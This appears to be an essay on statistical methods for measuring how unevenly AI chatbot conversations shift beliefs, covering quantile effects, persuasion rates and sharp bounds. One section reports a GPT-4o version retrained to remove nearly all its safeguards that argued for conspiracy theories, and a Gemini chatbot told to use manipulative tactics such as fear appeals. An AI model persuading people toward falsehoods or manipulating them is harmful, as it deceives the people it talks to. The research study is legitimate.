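In population C, the quantile treatment effect is 0.7 points at the 10th percentile, 1.6 at the median, 7.2 at the 90th, 11.5 at the 95th and 17.5 at the 99th. The steep rise correctly indicates that the effects are unequal and that the difference between the groups is concentrated among the largest changes. But these values aren't effects on individuals, which are all either 0 or 30 points. The person at the 99th percentile of the treated group isn't a counterpart of the person at the 99th percentile of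 the control group, who got there through retest noise alone.

An example with two people shows how far the two kinds of effect can diverge. Suppose Ruth and Omar rate the same claim, and we could see both potential outcomes for each of them.

| | Without chatbot | With chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40 | 63 | +23 |
| Omar | 60 | 43 | −17 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 40 | 43 | +3 |
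| Higher of the two ratings | 60 | 63 | +3 |

The chatbot moves Ruth up by 23 points and Omar down by 17, so they swap ranks. In a trial, we see only the bottom two rows. We would estimate a quantile treatment effect of 3 points at both ranks, the same as if each person had moved up by 3.

Quantile treatment effects equal individual effects only if treatment leaves people in the same order, an assumption called *rank invariance*. Bedoya and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, a person's individual effect is the quantile treatment effect at the rank they reach with treatment, plus a "mobility effect" for having changed rank. Ruth reaches the higher rank, where the quantile effect is 3 points. The control rating at that rank is 20 points above the lower one, so her mobility effect is 20 points and her individual effect is 23. Randomization identifies the quantile effect but not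 the mobility effect.

Bedoya and colleagues reanalyzed data on 18,276 students from a trial in Brazil, in which some students took financial education lessons at school. The lessons raised the 25th percentile of test scores by 6.2 points and the 90th by 3.2. The narrower spread of scores implies that the lessons affected students unequally, but it doesn't show that weaker students gained more, because the data would look the same if students had changed places in the ranking.

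The measure that Siegel and colleagues propose for drug trials has the same limitation. They sort each group from the smallest to the largest improvement, pair people at matching percentiles, and take the SD of the differences, scaled by the SD under placebo. This measures how much the quantile treatment effects vary. The result would be zero for Ruth and Omar. A value clearly above zero is evidence of unequal effects, but effects can be unequal even when the value is near zero.

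Eleven trials with 23 active treatment groups produced five significant results, without correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce about one. Two of the trials tested a drug for binge eating and gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. But patients can't have fewer than zero binge days a week, so the drug can't reduce binge days for someone who would have stopped on placebo. That limit alone could make the drug's effect differ between patients.

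Siegel and colleagues go too far when they suggest telling patients that half of those who start the antidepressant venlafaxine gain 4 points over placebo and half gain nothing. The data show a gap between the groups at some percentiles. Converting that gap into a share of patients who benefit requires assuming that patients would rank in the same order on the drug as on placebo.

Rank invariance is a particularly poor assumption for large belief shifts. Someone whose rating goes from 49 to 99 after a conversation about chemtrails overtakes most of the people who started above them. The assumption is more reasonable when everyone moves a little, but in that case there are no large individual shifts to detect.

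Estimates of percentiles near the ends of the distribution are also imprecise, because few observations fall there. Bedoya and colleagues advise against estimating quantile effects beyond roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles with standard methods. In population D, the people whose beliefs changed are almost exactly the top 5%.

### Large shifts toward and away from conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues published exceedance curves for their conspiracy experiments. In Study 1, which included the chemtrails participant, 1,092 people each described a theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Both chatbots ran on a version of GPT-4o that the research organization FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. They argued the assigned side in at least 97% of conversations. Participants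 could end the conversation after two messages and could send at most ten. They then rated the theory again.

Belief shifted by similar amounts on average, rising 13.6 points among people whose chatbot argued for the theory and falling 12.1 among people whose chatbot argued against it. Shifts of at least 10 or 20 points were more common toward the theory, but shifts of at least 40 points were more common away from it. With about 546 people in each group, 16% of those who heard arguments against the theory (roughly 87 people) moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7% of the other group (roughly 38) moved that far toward it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between the groups was 0.12. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported 13.7 points instead of 13.6, 8% instead of 7%, and a gap of 0.11 instead of 0.12.

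Costello and colleagues interpret the pattern as two kinds of persuasion. Arguments for a theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it more fully. They suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes, but say this needs more research.

The main evidence about large shifts is the direct comparison of 16% with 7% at the 40-point threshold, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce in groups this size. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is also significant, but it is based on the maximum gap between the two curves, which is 12 percentage points. The gap at the 40-point threshold is 9, so the maximum must be somewhere else, possibly among the small shifts.

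Costello and colleagues examined the whole distribution only after seeing the data, which makes the 40-point threshold less convincing than one chosen in advance. They later found the same pattern in Study 4, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But it may not hold everywhere, because the earlier version describes the effects in the two directions as comparable in Study 2, which used the standard GPT-4o.

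Without a comparison group that received no persuasion, we can't tell how many people would have moved 40 points anyway. This affects the percentages more than the gap between them, since such movement probably accounts for little of the gap. If 4% of each group had set the second slider at random, about 0.6% of the group would show large falls, or about 0.3% large rises.

A more serious problem is that ratings had less room to rise than to fall, because the average starting rating was 55. The published effect sizes imply that starting ratings had an SD of about 11.5. If starting ratings followed a normal distribution cut off at the entry limits of 25 and 75, about 65% of people had room for a 40-point rise and about 89% had room for a 40-point fall.

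One way to adjust for this is to ask how many large falls there would have been with as little room as there was for rises:

16% × 0.65 / 0.89 ≈ 12%

The gap then shrinks from 9 percentage points to about 5, so unequal room would explain roughly half of it.

This adjustment may be too small because it treats everyone with enough room as equally likely to move 40 points. Someone who starts at 55 has to cover 73% of the distance to 0 to fall by 40, but 89% of the distance to 100 to rise by 40. Suppose that 16% of people cover at least 73% of the available distance in either direction, and that they are spread evenly between 73% and 100%. About 6.5% would then cover at least 89%, which is close to the 7% who rose by 40 points, so unequal room would explain the entire gap. An even spread probably overstates the problem, since people who become convinced often choose the labeled end of the slider.

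Unequal room to move on the scale could therefore explain anywhere from about half of the gap to nearly all of it. The replication in Study 4 makes chance a less likely explanation, but it has the same problem if participants again started closer to 100 than to 0. A better test would compare only people who started at exactly 50, because they could move equally far in either direction. Costello and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could run this test.

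## Counting people who cross a threshold

Researchers can also record only which side each person ends up on, instead of their position on the 0 to 100 scale. Votes and petition signatures are already yes-or-no outcomes. For beliefs, using a yes-or-no outcome makes it easier to work out how many people a chatbot could have won over, but it discards information about how far each person moved.

### Bounds from two percentages

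Suppose that in a large trial, 60% of the people who talked to a chatbot end up supporting a policy, compared with 50% of controls. The chatbot raised support by 10 percentage points, but it may have persuaded more than 10% of people to support the policy and turned others against it. The table shows the two most extreme populations that fit these results.

| Type of person | Fewest persuaded | Most persuaded |
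|---|---|---|
| Supports the policy either way | 50% | 10% |
| Persuaded: supports it only after the conversation | 10% | 50% |
| Pushed away: supports it only without the conversation | 0% | 40% |
| Doesn't support it either way | 40% | 0% |

Both populations would produce the same data, so the share persuaded could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the share pushed away anywhere from 0% to 40%. The share persuaded can't exceed 50% because the other half would have supported the policy anyway. Each persuaded person beyond the first 10% must be offset by someone the chatbot pushed away, or the difference would be larger than 10 points. These are sharp bounds, so more participants wouldn't narrow them.

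Asking people for their view beforehand can narrow these bounds. Suppose half the participants start as opponents and half as supporters. Among the initial opponents, 30% of the treated group and 10% of controls end up as supporters. Among the initial supporters, 90% of both groups do. Total support is still 60% in the treated group and 50% among controls. But the chatbot can have persuaded at most 30% of the initial opponents, because only 30% of those treated ended up as supporters. It can have persuaded at most 10% of the initial supporters, because only 10% would have stopped being supporters without it. Across all participants, the share persuaded is now between 10% and 20%, and the share pushed away is between 0% and 10%.

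### The persuasion rate

A 10-point rise is more impressive when few people were left to persuade. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan took this into account in a 2007 study of how Fox News affected voting, which introduced the *persuasion rate*. This is the share of people a message wins over among those who would not have taken its side without it. It leaves out what Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, call "preaching to the converted". If the message pushes nobody away, the rate is the average effect divided by the share of people still to be won:

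persuasion rate = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

So the chatbot persuaded 20% of those it could have persuaded. This calculation assumes no backlash, because only then does the 10-point difference equal the share persuaded. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, also give the sharp bounds without that assumption. Here the bounds are 20% and 100%, so the same data would also fit a chatbot that persuaded everyone it could have.

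Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, point out that an average effect can be small because few people were open to persuasion or because the message worked on only a small share of them. The persuasion rate is 30% if support rises from 90% to 93%, but 3.3% if it rises from 10% to 13%. They also define a backward rate, the share of eventual supporters who would not have been supporters without the message. In the example with 60% support with the message and 50% without it, this rate is 10/60, or 17%, if there is no backlash, and anything from 17% to 83% otherwise.

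For a yes-or-no outcome, the no-backlash assumption rules out only conversations that move someone from support to opposition. Someone who would have answered 52 without the conversation and answers 48 after it violates the assumption, but an opponent who hardens from 20 to 5 doesn't, because that person opposes the policy either way. Jun and Lee suggest that forceful or manipulative messages may provoke resistance through distrust or annoyance. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found signs that people with more extreme views became entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. This kind of entrenchment would leave the persuasion rate correct, but a yes-or-no outcome wouldn't detect it.

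The simple formula also requires that everyone in the treated group receives the message and nobody in the control group does. Chatbot trials come close to this, but many media studies don't. In one experiment, researchers gave people free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*, but not everyone read it, and many people in the control group read a newspaper anyway. When Jun and Lee applied economists' older formula for such cases, they got a persuasion rate of 110%. Their own method put the rate between 7% and 63%.

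### Televised debates and the choice of denominator

*Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2026) shows how much the denominator matters by reanalyzing surveys about televised election debates. In the data, collected by Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons, people stated their voting intention before an election and reported their actual vote afterwards. The outcome is whether the two matched. Jun and Lee compared people who gave their intention in the three days before a debate with people who gave it on the day of the debate or in the three days after.

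| Sample | Matched before the debate | Difference after it (percentage points) | Persuasion rate | Backward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 79.9% | 0.68 | 3.37% | 0.84% |
| Under 50 | 78.0% | 1.06 | 4.83% | 1.34% |
| United States | 87.3% | 0.65 | 5.09% | 0.74% |

Dividing the 0.68-point difference by the fifth of voters whose intention would not otherwise have matched their vote gives a persuasion rate of 3.37%. Dividing it by the four fifths whose intention did match after the debate gives a backward rate of 0.84%. The denominator can also change which group looks more persuadable. People under 50 show a larger difference than Americans but a lower persuasion rate, because a smaller share of Americans was left to influence. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that either group was more persuadable.

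All the effects in this table are upper bounds, and the true values could be zero. Interview dates were not random, and people interviewed later were closer to the election, so their intentions would have matched their votes slightly more often anyway. The outcome also treats an undecided voter who settles on a candidate the same as a voter who switches candidates. The 3.37% is therefore not an estimate of how many people changed their minds about whom to support.

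### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes the largest set of AI experiments to report results this way, with nine studies and 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated a public policy from 0 to 100, split imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, or stated a preference between two invented health supplements. Most then talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. They gave another version only its goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read static information cards, which also favored one side.

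Participants *flipped* if they started on the side of 50 that the chatbot or cards opposed and ended on the other side. Ending at exactly 50 also counted as a flip in the health studies, but not in the policy studies. Participants who started at exactly 50 or on the favored side could only *strengthen*, which meant covering at least half the remaining distance to the favored end of the scale.

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which are the odds of flipping with a chatbot divided by the odds with the cards. The odds are the share of people who flipped divided by the share who didn't. The percentages in the table come from their published counts, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

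| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot, goal only | Chatbot, told to manipulate | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
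| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |

Odds ratios are easy to misread when the outcome is common. The odds ratio for finance is 3.44, but the flip rate was less than twice as high with the manipulative chatbot (65%) as with the cards (35%). By the bounds above, between 30% and 65% of the people who could flip would have done so with the chatbot but not with the cards.

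The ratios also depend heavily on how persuasive the cards were. The manipulative chatbot strengthened preferences more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), yet the odds ratio is 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, strengthened preferences nearly as often as the chatbot, while the finance cards rarely did. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may partly explain why the chatbot seemed least effective in health. The studies also had no group that received no persuasion.

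The health results also include a case where a no-backlash assumption fails. Among eligible people, 50% strengthened their preference after talking to the chatbot that had only a goal, compared with 58% after reading the cards. If the chatbot had worked at least as well as the cards for everyone, its percentage would not be lower, except by chance. The best estimate is that at least 8% of eligible people would have strengthened their preference after the cards but not after the conversation.

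Some outcomes were actions, which can be counted without choosing a cutoff on a scale. In the policy studies, about 40% of people who talked to the manipulative chatbot agreed to sign a petition for its side, compared with 34% of people who read the cards (odds ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.58).

### Five categories of belief change

A flip rate puts everyone who stays on the same side in one category. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used finer categories in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Their 304 American participants each rated 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions, before and after reading an AI-generated answer. Participants couldn't set the rating slider to exactly 50.

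| Category | What the participant did | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Moved from the opposite side to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | Already agreed with the AI and became surer | 28.7% |
| Weakening | Still disagreed, but less strongly | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | Gave exactly the same rating | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moved against the AI's position | 19.3% |

The 22.1% in the "unchanged" row is evidence against everyone moving a little every time. But the slider marked each participant's earlier rating, which made it easy to repeat. A one-point slip was also enough to change a response's category, so beliefs may have stayed the same more than 22.1% of the time. The categories don't show whether there is a heavy tail, because a reinforcement can be a shift of one point or forty.

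These are percentages of responses, not of people. A 21% flip rate could mean that some participants flipped whenever they could, or that everyone flipped occasionally. A flip was possible only when the AI initially disagreed with the participant, which happened in about 43% of cases, so participants flipped in nearly half of the cases where they could.

About 5% of responses must also have moved away from the AI's side, since 21% moved to it and agreement with the AI rose by about 16 percentage points, averaged over the two kinds of statement. Some of these participants had probably misunderstood the AI's answer, because people misidentified the AI's side in 9.8% of cases. When Wu and colleagues reclassified the responses by the side people thought the AI had taken, deviations fell from 19.3% to 12.2%.

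Flip rates and averages can lead to different conclusions about which messages are more persuasive. Answers in a highly confident tone moved ratings toward the AI's side by an average of 13.2 points, compared with 10.6 for hesitant answers, a difference that was significant in a regression. But the confident tone didn't significantly increase the number of people who changed sides.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Wu et al., 2026), a study of 83 people, also had no control group. Of the people who talked to a chatbot that opposed their view, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced and 33% of those whose chatbot agreed with them. Compared with the balanced chatbot, the opposing one raised the rate by 28 percentage points, about half the effect a reader might infer from the 59% alone.

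### Small flips and large shifts that don't count

A count of flips doesn't measure how far beliefs moved. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 95 to 55 doesn't, although it is 20 times as large. The chemtrails participant's move from 49 to 99 also counts as just one flip. DeepMind's definition of strengthening has a similar problem near the ends of the scale. A move from 96 to 98 qualifies because it covers half the remaining distance to 100, while a move from 52 to 75 doesn't because it covers slightly less than half.

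The flip rate therefore depends on both where people start and how far the chatbot moves them. The next table shows what share of each example population would flip if everyone started at the same rating and there were no retest noise.

| Population | All start at 48 | All start at 30 | All start at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone +3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B: half +6 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| C: 10% +30 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
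| D: 5% +60 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| E: 20% +30, 10% −30 | 20% | 20% | 0% |

When everyone starts at 48, population A has the highest flip rate and population D the lowest, although D has the largest individual shifts. When everyone starts at 15, only population D has any flips.

Retest noise makes flips near the midpoint even less informative. With the example's 12 points of noise, 43% of untreated people who start at 48 would end up above 50, compared with 53% in population A and 46% in population D. Even with a control group, the chatbot that shifts everyone slightly (A) would seem to have changed more minds than the one that shifts a few people a lot (D).

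A paper that reports a flip rate should also give the rate for a group that received no persuasion, and the number of people in each group who could have flipped. It should count crossings in both directions, explain how it classified people who started or ended at exactly 50, and give percentages alongside any odds ratios. A second count of only the people who moved from 40 or below to 60 or above would remove most accidental flips, since fewer than 5% of untreated people would cross that gap through noise alone. The paper should also show the exceedance curves for both groups.

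## How far a trial can pin down the share of people moved a lot

To know how common large shifts are, researchers need the share of people whose individual effect exceeded a threshold such as 20 or 40 points. A count of flips doesn't provide that share. No trial can measure it directly, but a trial with a control group sets a minimum and a maximum for it. With the running example's 12 points of retest noise, the minimum and maximum are usually far apart.

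### Two pairings of the same data

Even with unlimited participants, a trial would reveal only how change scores are distributed with the chatbot and without it. It would not reveal how each person's score with the chatbot compares with the score that person would have had without it, because the treated and control groups are independent random samples (Fan and Park, 2010). *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* shows how to estimate the bounds that such data place on the distribution of individual effects.

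Suppose a population has four equally common kinds of people. Without the chatbot, their ratings would change by −14, −4, 4 and 14 points between the first and second rating. In the treated group, the changes are −11, −1, 7 and 17 points, each for a quarter of the people. The table shows two ways to pair the untreated changes with the treated ones.

| Change without chatbot | Change with chatbot, same order | Effect | Change with chatbot, reshuffled | Effect |
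|---|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | −11 | +3 | 7 | +21 |
| −4 | −1 | +3 | 17 | +21 |
| 4 | 7 | +3 | −11 | −15 |
| 14 | 17 | +3 | −1 | −15 |

If the chatbot leaves people's scores in the same order, it moves everyone by 3 points, as in population A. If it changes the order, it moves half the people 21 points toward its position and the other half 15 points away from it. The average effect and every quantile treatment effect are 3 points in both cases, as with Ruth and Omar, so no statistical test could distinguish the two populations.

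The reshuffled version is hard to believe, because the chatbot would have to raise the ratings of exactly those people whose ratings would otherwise have fallen. But the data can't confirm this judgment about people.

The same problem arises in population A with normally distributed noise of 12 points. Fan and Park (2009), in *Partial Identification of the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Its Confidence Sets*, give formulas for normal distributions, which lead to these results:

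| How the scores pair up | Individual effects | Share above 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | Everyone +3 | 0% |
| At random | Mean 3, SD 17 | 16% |
| Reverse order | Mean 3, SD 24 | 24% |
| Whatever maximizes the share above 20 | 48% average +23, 52% average −15 | 48% |

Pairing the scores in reverse order makes the effects vary as much as possible. It doesn't maximize the share of people with effects above 20, because it gives some people far larger effects than they need to pass that threshold.

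### The minimum and the maximum

To derive the limits, let F0(x) be the share of the control group whose change score is x or less, and let F1(x) be the same share for the treated group. Let d be a threshold for the effect and y be any number.

Consider the people who would change by at most y − d without the chatbot. If their individual effect is d or less, they will change by at most y with it. So if the treated group has fewer people at or below y than the control group has at or below y − d, effects larger than d must account for the shortfall. Researchers can try every y and keep the largest shortfall:

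share with an effect above d ≥ largest value, over y, of F0(y − d) − F1(y)

If the difference is never positive, the minimum is zero.

The maximum comes from looking at the people who change by at most y *with* the chatbot. If their effect is larger than d, they would have changed by less than y − d without it. So if the treated group has more people at or below y than the control group has strictly below y − d, the excess must consist of people with effects of d or less:

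share with an effect above d ≤ 1 − largest value, over y, of [F1(y) − share of controls strictly below y − d]

When d is zero, the minimum share is the largest amount by which the control group's cumulative curve exceeds the treated group's. In population A, this is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of 0.10. The data therefore show only that the chatbot raised the ratings of at least 10% of people, although it raised everyone's.

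According to *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025), Andrey Kolmogorov asked what can be inferred about the distribution of a sum of two quantities from their separate distributions. G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf solved the problem independently, and statisticians now usually call the resulting limits Makarov bounds. Fan and Park later applied a version for differences to treatment effects.

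Zhang and Richardson also correct the version that Fan and Park used. For the maximum, the older formula subtracts the share of controls at or below y − d, but it should subtract only the share strictly below y − d. The two shares are the same if no two people have the same score, but ratings are usually whole numbers, so ties are common.

In an example adapted from theirs, people can answer disagree, unsure or agree. Among controls, 50% disagree, 20% are unsure and 30% agree. In the treated group, 20% disagree, 10% are unsure and 70% agree. At most 50% of people can have moved two steps, from disagreeing to agreeing, because only 50% would have disagreed without the treatment. The older formula gives the correct minimum of 20%, but its maximum of 70% is too high.

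On a 0 to 100 slider, the older formula can overstate the maximum by at most the largest share of controls with the same change score. That share could be large, because many people repeat their first rating exactly. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 22% of ratings didn't change. Researchers who use the older formula with whole-number ratings can fix the problem by setting the threshold at 20.5 instead of 20.

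The correction also addresses whether any population actually reaches the limits. Some pairing of the scores always produces exactly the minimum share, but sometimes pairings can only approach the maximum. Suppose ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, both with and without the chatbot. The chatbot could have raised 99% of people by 1 point and lowered the top 1% by 99 points, leaving the distribution unchanged. It could also have raised 99.9% of people by a tenth of a point. It can't have raised everyone, because then the average would have risen. The gap between 99.9% and 100% hardly matters in practice, but the example also shows that one person in a hundred may have moved from one end of the scale to the other even when the two distributions are identical.

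The limits apply to one threshold at a time. In general, no single pairing produces the maximum share at every threshold, so a curve drawn through the maximums doesn't describe any possible population.

### Large effects in the example populations

In population D, 5% of people move by 60 points. If the noise is 12 points, the best choice of y for detecting effects above 20 points is about 51. The change score is 31 or less for 99.5% of controls and 51 or less for 96.1% of the treated group. Subtracting the second share from the first shows that at least 3.4% of people must have moved by more than 20 points. For effects above 40 points, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 0.4%.

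The next table gives the minimum and maximum shares for populations A, C and D, with two levels of noise and unlimited participants.

| Population | Effects above | True share | Possible range, noise SD 12 | Possible range, noise SD 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone +3 | 20 points | 0% | 0–48% | 0–9% |
| C: 10% +30 | 20 points | 10% | 0–48% | 2.8–14% |
| D: 5% +60 | 20 points | 5% | 3.4–44% | 5.0–9.4% |
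| A: everyone +3 | 40 points | 0% | 0–12% | under 0.1% |
| C: 10% +30 | 40 points | 0% | 0–17% | 0–7% |
| D: 5% +60 | 40 points | 5% | 0.4–14% | 4.2–5.0% |

With 12 points of noise, populations A and C have practically the same range for the share of people moved by more than 20 points, although 100 people in 1,000 moved by 30 points in C and nobody did in A. The exceedance curves for C would show that the chatbot's effects were unequal, but not how many people moved by more than 20 points. The data guarantee a useful minimum for that number only if some effects exceed the threshold by a wide margin compared with the noise, and in C they exceed it by just 10 points.

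With 5 points of noise, the trial separates A from D almost perfectly at the 40-point threshold. Averaging several ratings of the same belief can reduce noise. If six ratings each have 12 points of independent noise, their average has 4.9. Averaging doesn't remove drift that affects all six ratings, and it also dilutes the chatbot's effect if the chatbot changes only one of them.

The minimum possible share is more useful than the maximum for detecting a heavy tail. Any minimum above zero shows that some people moved by more than the threshold, without assumptions about who they are or how the scores pair up. The maximum mostly reflects noise. In population A, it is 48% at the 20-point threshold, but the share could be that high only if the other 52% moved an average of 15 points away from the chatbot's position.

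If the chatbot pushed nobody away from its position, the 3-point average sets a much lower maximum on the share of people who moved a lot, 15% for moves of 20 points and 7.5% for moves of 40. In population D with 12 points of noise, the share who moved more than 20 points must then be between 3.4% and 15%.

The running example makes an even stronger assumption, that the noise is unrelated to the chatbot's effect. If a researcher knew this was true, they could work out the whole distribution of effects from a large enough trial. But real data can't confirm it, and it would be false if, for example, the people whose ratings were about to rise anyway were also the easiest to persuade.

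Real trials also have sampling error. With 1,000 people per group, the 3.4% minimum in population D has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the 0.4% minimum is indistinguishable from zero. Searching for the y with the largest difference adds bias, because the search tends to pick up chance differences. Fan and Park found that simple estimates make the range look narrower than it is, and developed a correction.

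All of these calculations require a control group that received no persuasion, which the main experiments of Costello and colleagues lacked.

### Many patients or few

Medical researchers also want to know whether a new treatment benefits many patients or only a few, which the average effect doesn't show. In *Inequality in treatment benefits*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2017) use trial data on graded outcomes, such as levels of disability, to estimate the smallest and largest possible share of patients who do better with the treatment than they would without it.

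Their method also lets researchers rule out some combinations of outcomes in advance, for instance by assuming that the treatment harms nobody. This narrows the range, but Huang and colleagues prove that the obvious estimate of it can then be wrong even in very large trials, and they offer an estimator that avoids the problem.

In a companion paper, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Constructing a Confidence Interval for the Fraction Who Benefit from Treatment*, add sampling error and apply the result to a trial of a new treatment for severe stroke, with 500 patients. The 95% confidence intervals for the share who benefited are:

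| Outcome | After 30 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1–18% | 5–34% |
| Disability | 0–64% | 3–86% |

For disability after 180 days, the trial's results are consistent both with a treatment that helps 3% of patients and with one that helps 86%. The survival results are more informative, partly because a treatment can save only people who would otherwise have died. Similarly, a chatbot's effect on a rare belief is easier to pin down than its effect on one that half the population holds.

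In these figures, a small improvement counts the same as a large one. Huang and colleagues note that their approach also works for the share of people who benefit by more than a chosen amount, which is more relevant to belief shifts.

### Predicting one person's effect

Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, study what a trial with unlimited participants can show about how much a treatment, such as a chatbot conversation, affected a given participant. They look for a prediction interval, a range that contains the individual effects of, say, 95% of people. Because the trial doesn't reveal how people's scores with the treatment pair up with their scores without it, the range has to work for every possible pairing.

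This requirement makes the range very wide. If some pairing gives more than 5% of people an effect above 45 points, a 95% range must extend above 45. In population A with 12 points of noise, the range must cover at least −44 to 50 points, even though the true effect is 3 points for everyone. With 5 points of noise, it must cover at least −17 to 23 points.

As the trial grows, this range doesn't shrink to a single number the way a confidence interval around the average does, because researchers still observe only one of each person's two possible outcomes.

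Zhang and Richardson give a rule for yes-or-no outcomes. If support for a policy ends up between 5% and 95% in each group, no 95% range can exclude any of three possibilities for a given person: the conversation won them over, had no effect on them or turned them against the policy. Most political questions fall well within those limits.

A narrow range can also mislead. Zhang and Richardson simulate a trial with 50,000 participants in which a treatment cures 3% of people, harms 1% and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 2.2), yet the 95% prediction interval contains only zero, because at least 95% of people must have been unaffected, given the data. Such an interval can leave out up to 5% of people, and in population D that 5% includes everyone whose belief changed.

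### Using what researchers know beforehand

As with yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can calculate the limits separately for groups of people with similar initial characteristics, then average the results. Fan and Park show that this generally narrows the limits and, in principle, never widens them.

Fava (2024), in *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, offers a more practical way to get the same benefit, which is to subtract from each person's outcome a prediction based on characteristics measured before treatment. Any such prediction can be used, because subtracting the same number from a person's outcomes with and without treatment leaves the individual effect unchanged. A good prediction removes much of the variation between people, so the two distributions overlap less and the limits move closer together.

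Change scores are a basic version of this method that uses the first rating as the prediction. Suppose researchers in the running example had only final ratings, with a standard deviation of 27 points among people who didn't use the chatbot. The maximum share of people moved more than 20 points in population A would then be 75% instead of 48%, and the guaranteed minimum in population D would be 0.2% instead of 3.4%.

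Researchers can use machine learning to make more elaborate predictions. Fava suggests building the prediction with one part of the data and calculating the limits with the rest. A bad prediction then makes the limits wider than necessary, but they are still valid. An irrelevant characteristic only adds noise, so adjusting for it can make the range wider than it would be with no adjustment.

If the predictions are good enough, the range of possible shares can shrink to a single number. Suppose people with certain characteristics would change by between −5 and 5 points without the chatbot and by between 30 and 40 points with it. The chatbot's effect on each of them must then be at least 25 points, because the smallest possible difference between the two changes is 30 − 5. This works without predicting anyone's exact score, as long as the two predicted ranges are far enough apart.

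Fava applied the method to five trials of small loans to poor households, all of which had reported no average effect. The minimum share of people who benefited from access to credit ranged from 2.9% to 26.1% across the trials, and the minimum share who would have been better off without it ranged from 2.8% to 26.0%. The loans therefore helped some people and harmed others despite the flat averages. These shares include any benefit or harm, however small, so they don't show that anyone's life changed dramatically.

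More information about a person can also make their effect harder to predict. In an invented example from Zhang and Richardson, people with one characteristic have a good outcome 95% of the time with treatment and 5% of the time without it, so at least 90% of them must have benefited. Among those who also have a second characteristic, the figures are 80% and 20%, so the guaranteed minimum is only 60%. How confidently researchers can predict the effect on someone with both characteristics therefore depends on which group they use. The range of possible shares who benefited still doesn't widen on average across all groups, because a narrower range for people without the second characteristic offsets the wider range for people with both.

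### The price of assuming rank invariance

Researchers can get from any trial a single estimate of the share of people moved a lot if they assume rank invariance, which means that treatment doesn't change how people rank on the outcome. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports results with and without this assumption.

Their experiment covered about 4,500 clients of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. The standard loan let borrowers repay whenever they liked within three months. The researchers randomly assigned some borrowers to a contract with three monthly payments and a small fee for paying late. The monthly contract lowered the average cost of borrowing by 19%, mainly by helping people keep up their payments and avoid losing their jewelry. When other borrowers could choose between the contracts, only 11% chose the monthly payments.

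Without assumptions about how the outcomes pair up, the share of borrowers who saved nothing with monthly payments could be anywhere from 4% to 72% (95% confidence interval for the upper figure 69% to 75%), so at least 28% must have saved money. Assuming rank invariance, about 90% saved money.

So the data alone support 28%, and the other 62 percentage points come from the assumption. DiTraglia and colleagues call this assumption strong, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. They suggest that the monthly deadline led some borrowers to commit to repaying and others to give up before they had paid much. If so, borrowers with similar costs under the standard contract could have very different costs under the new one.

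The 28% minimum still supports one of the study's main conclusions. Only 11% of borrowers chose monthly payments, so at least 17% would have saved money with a contract they didn't choose. A low minimum could also be enough for a persuasion study meant only to find out whether a chatbot moved anyone by more than 40 points.

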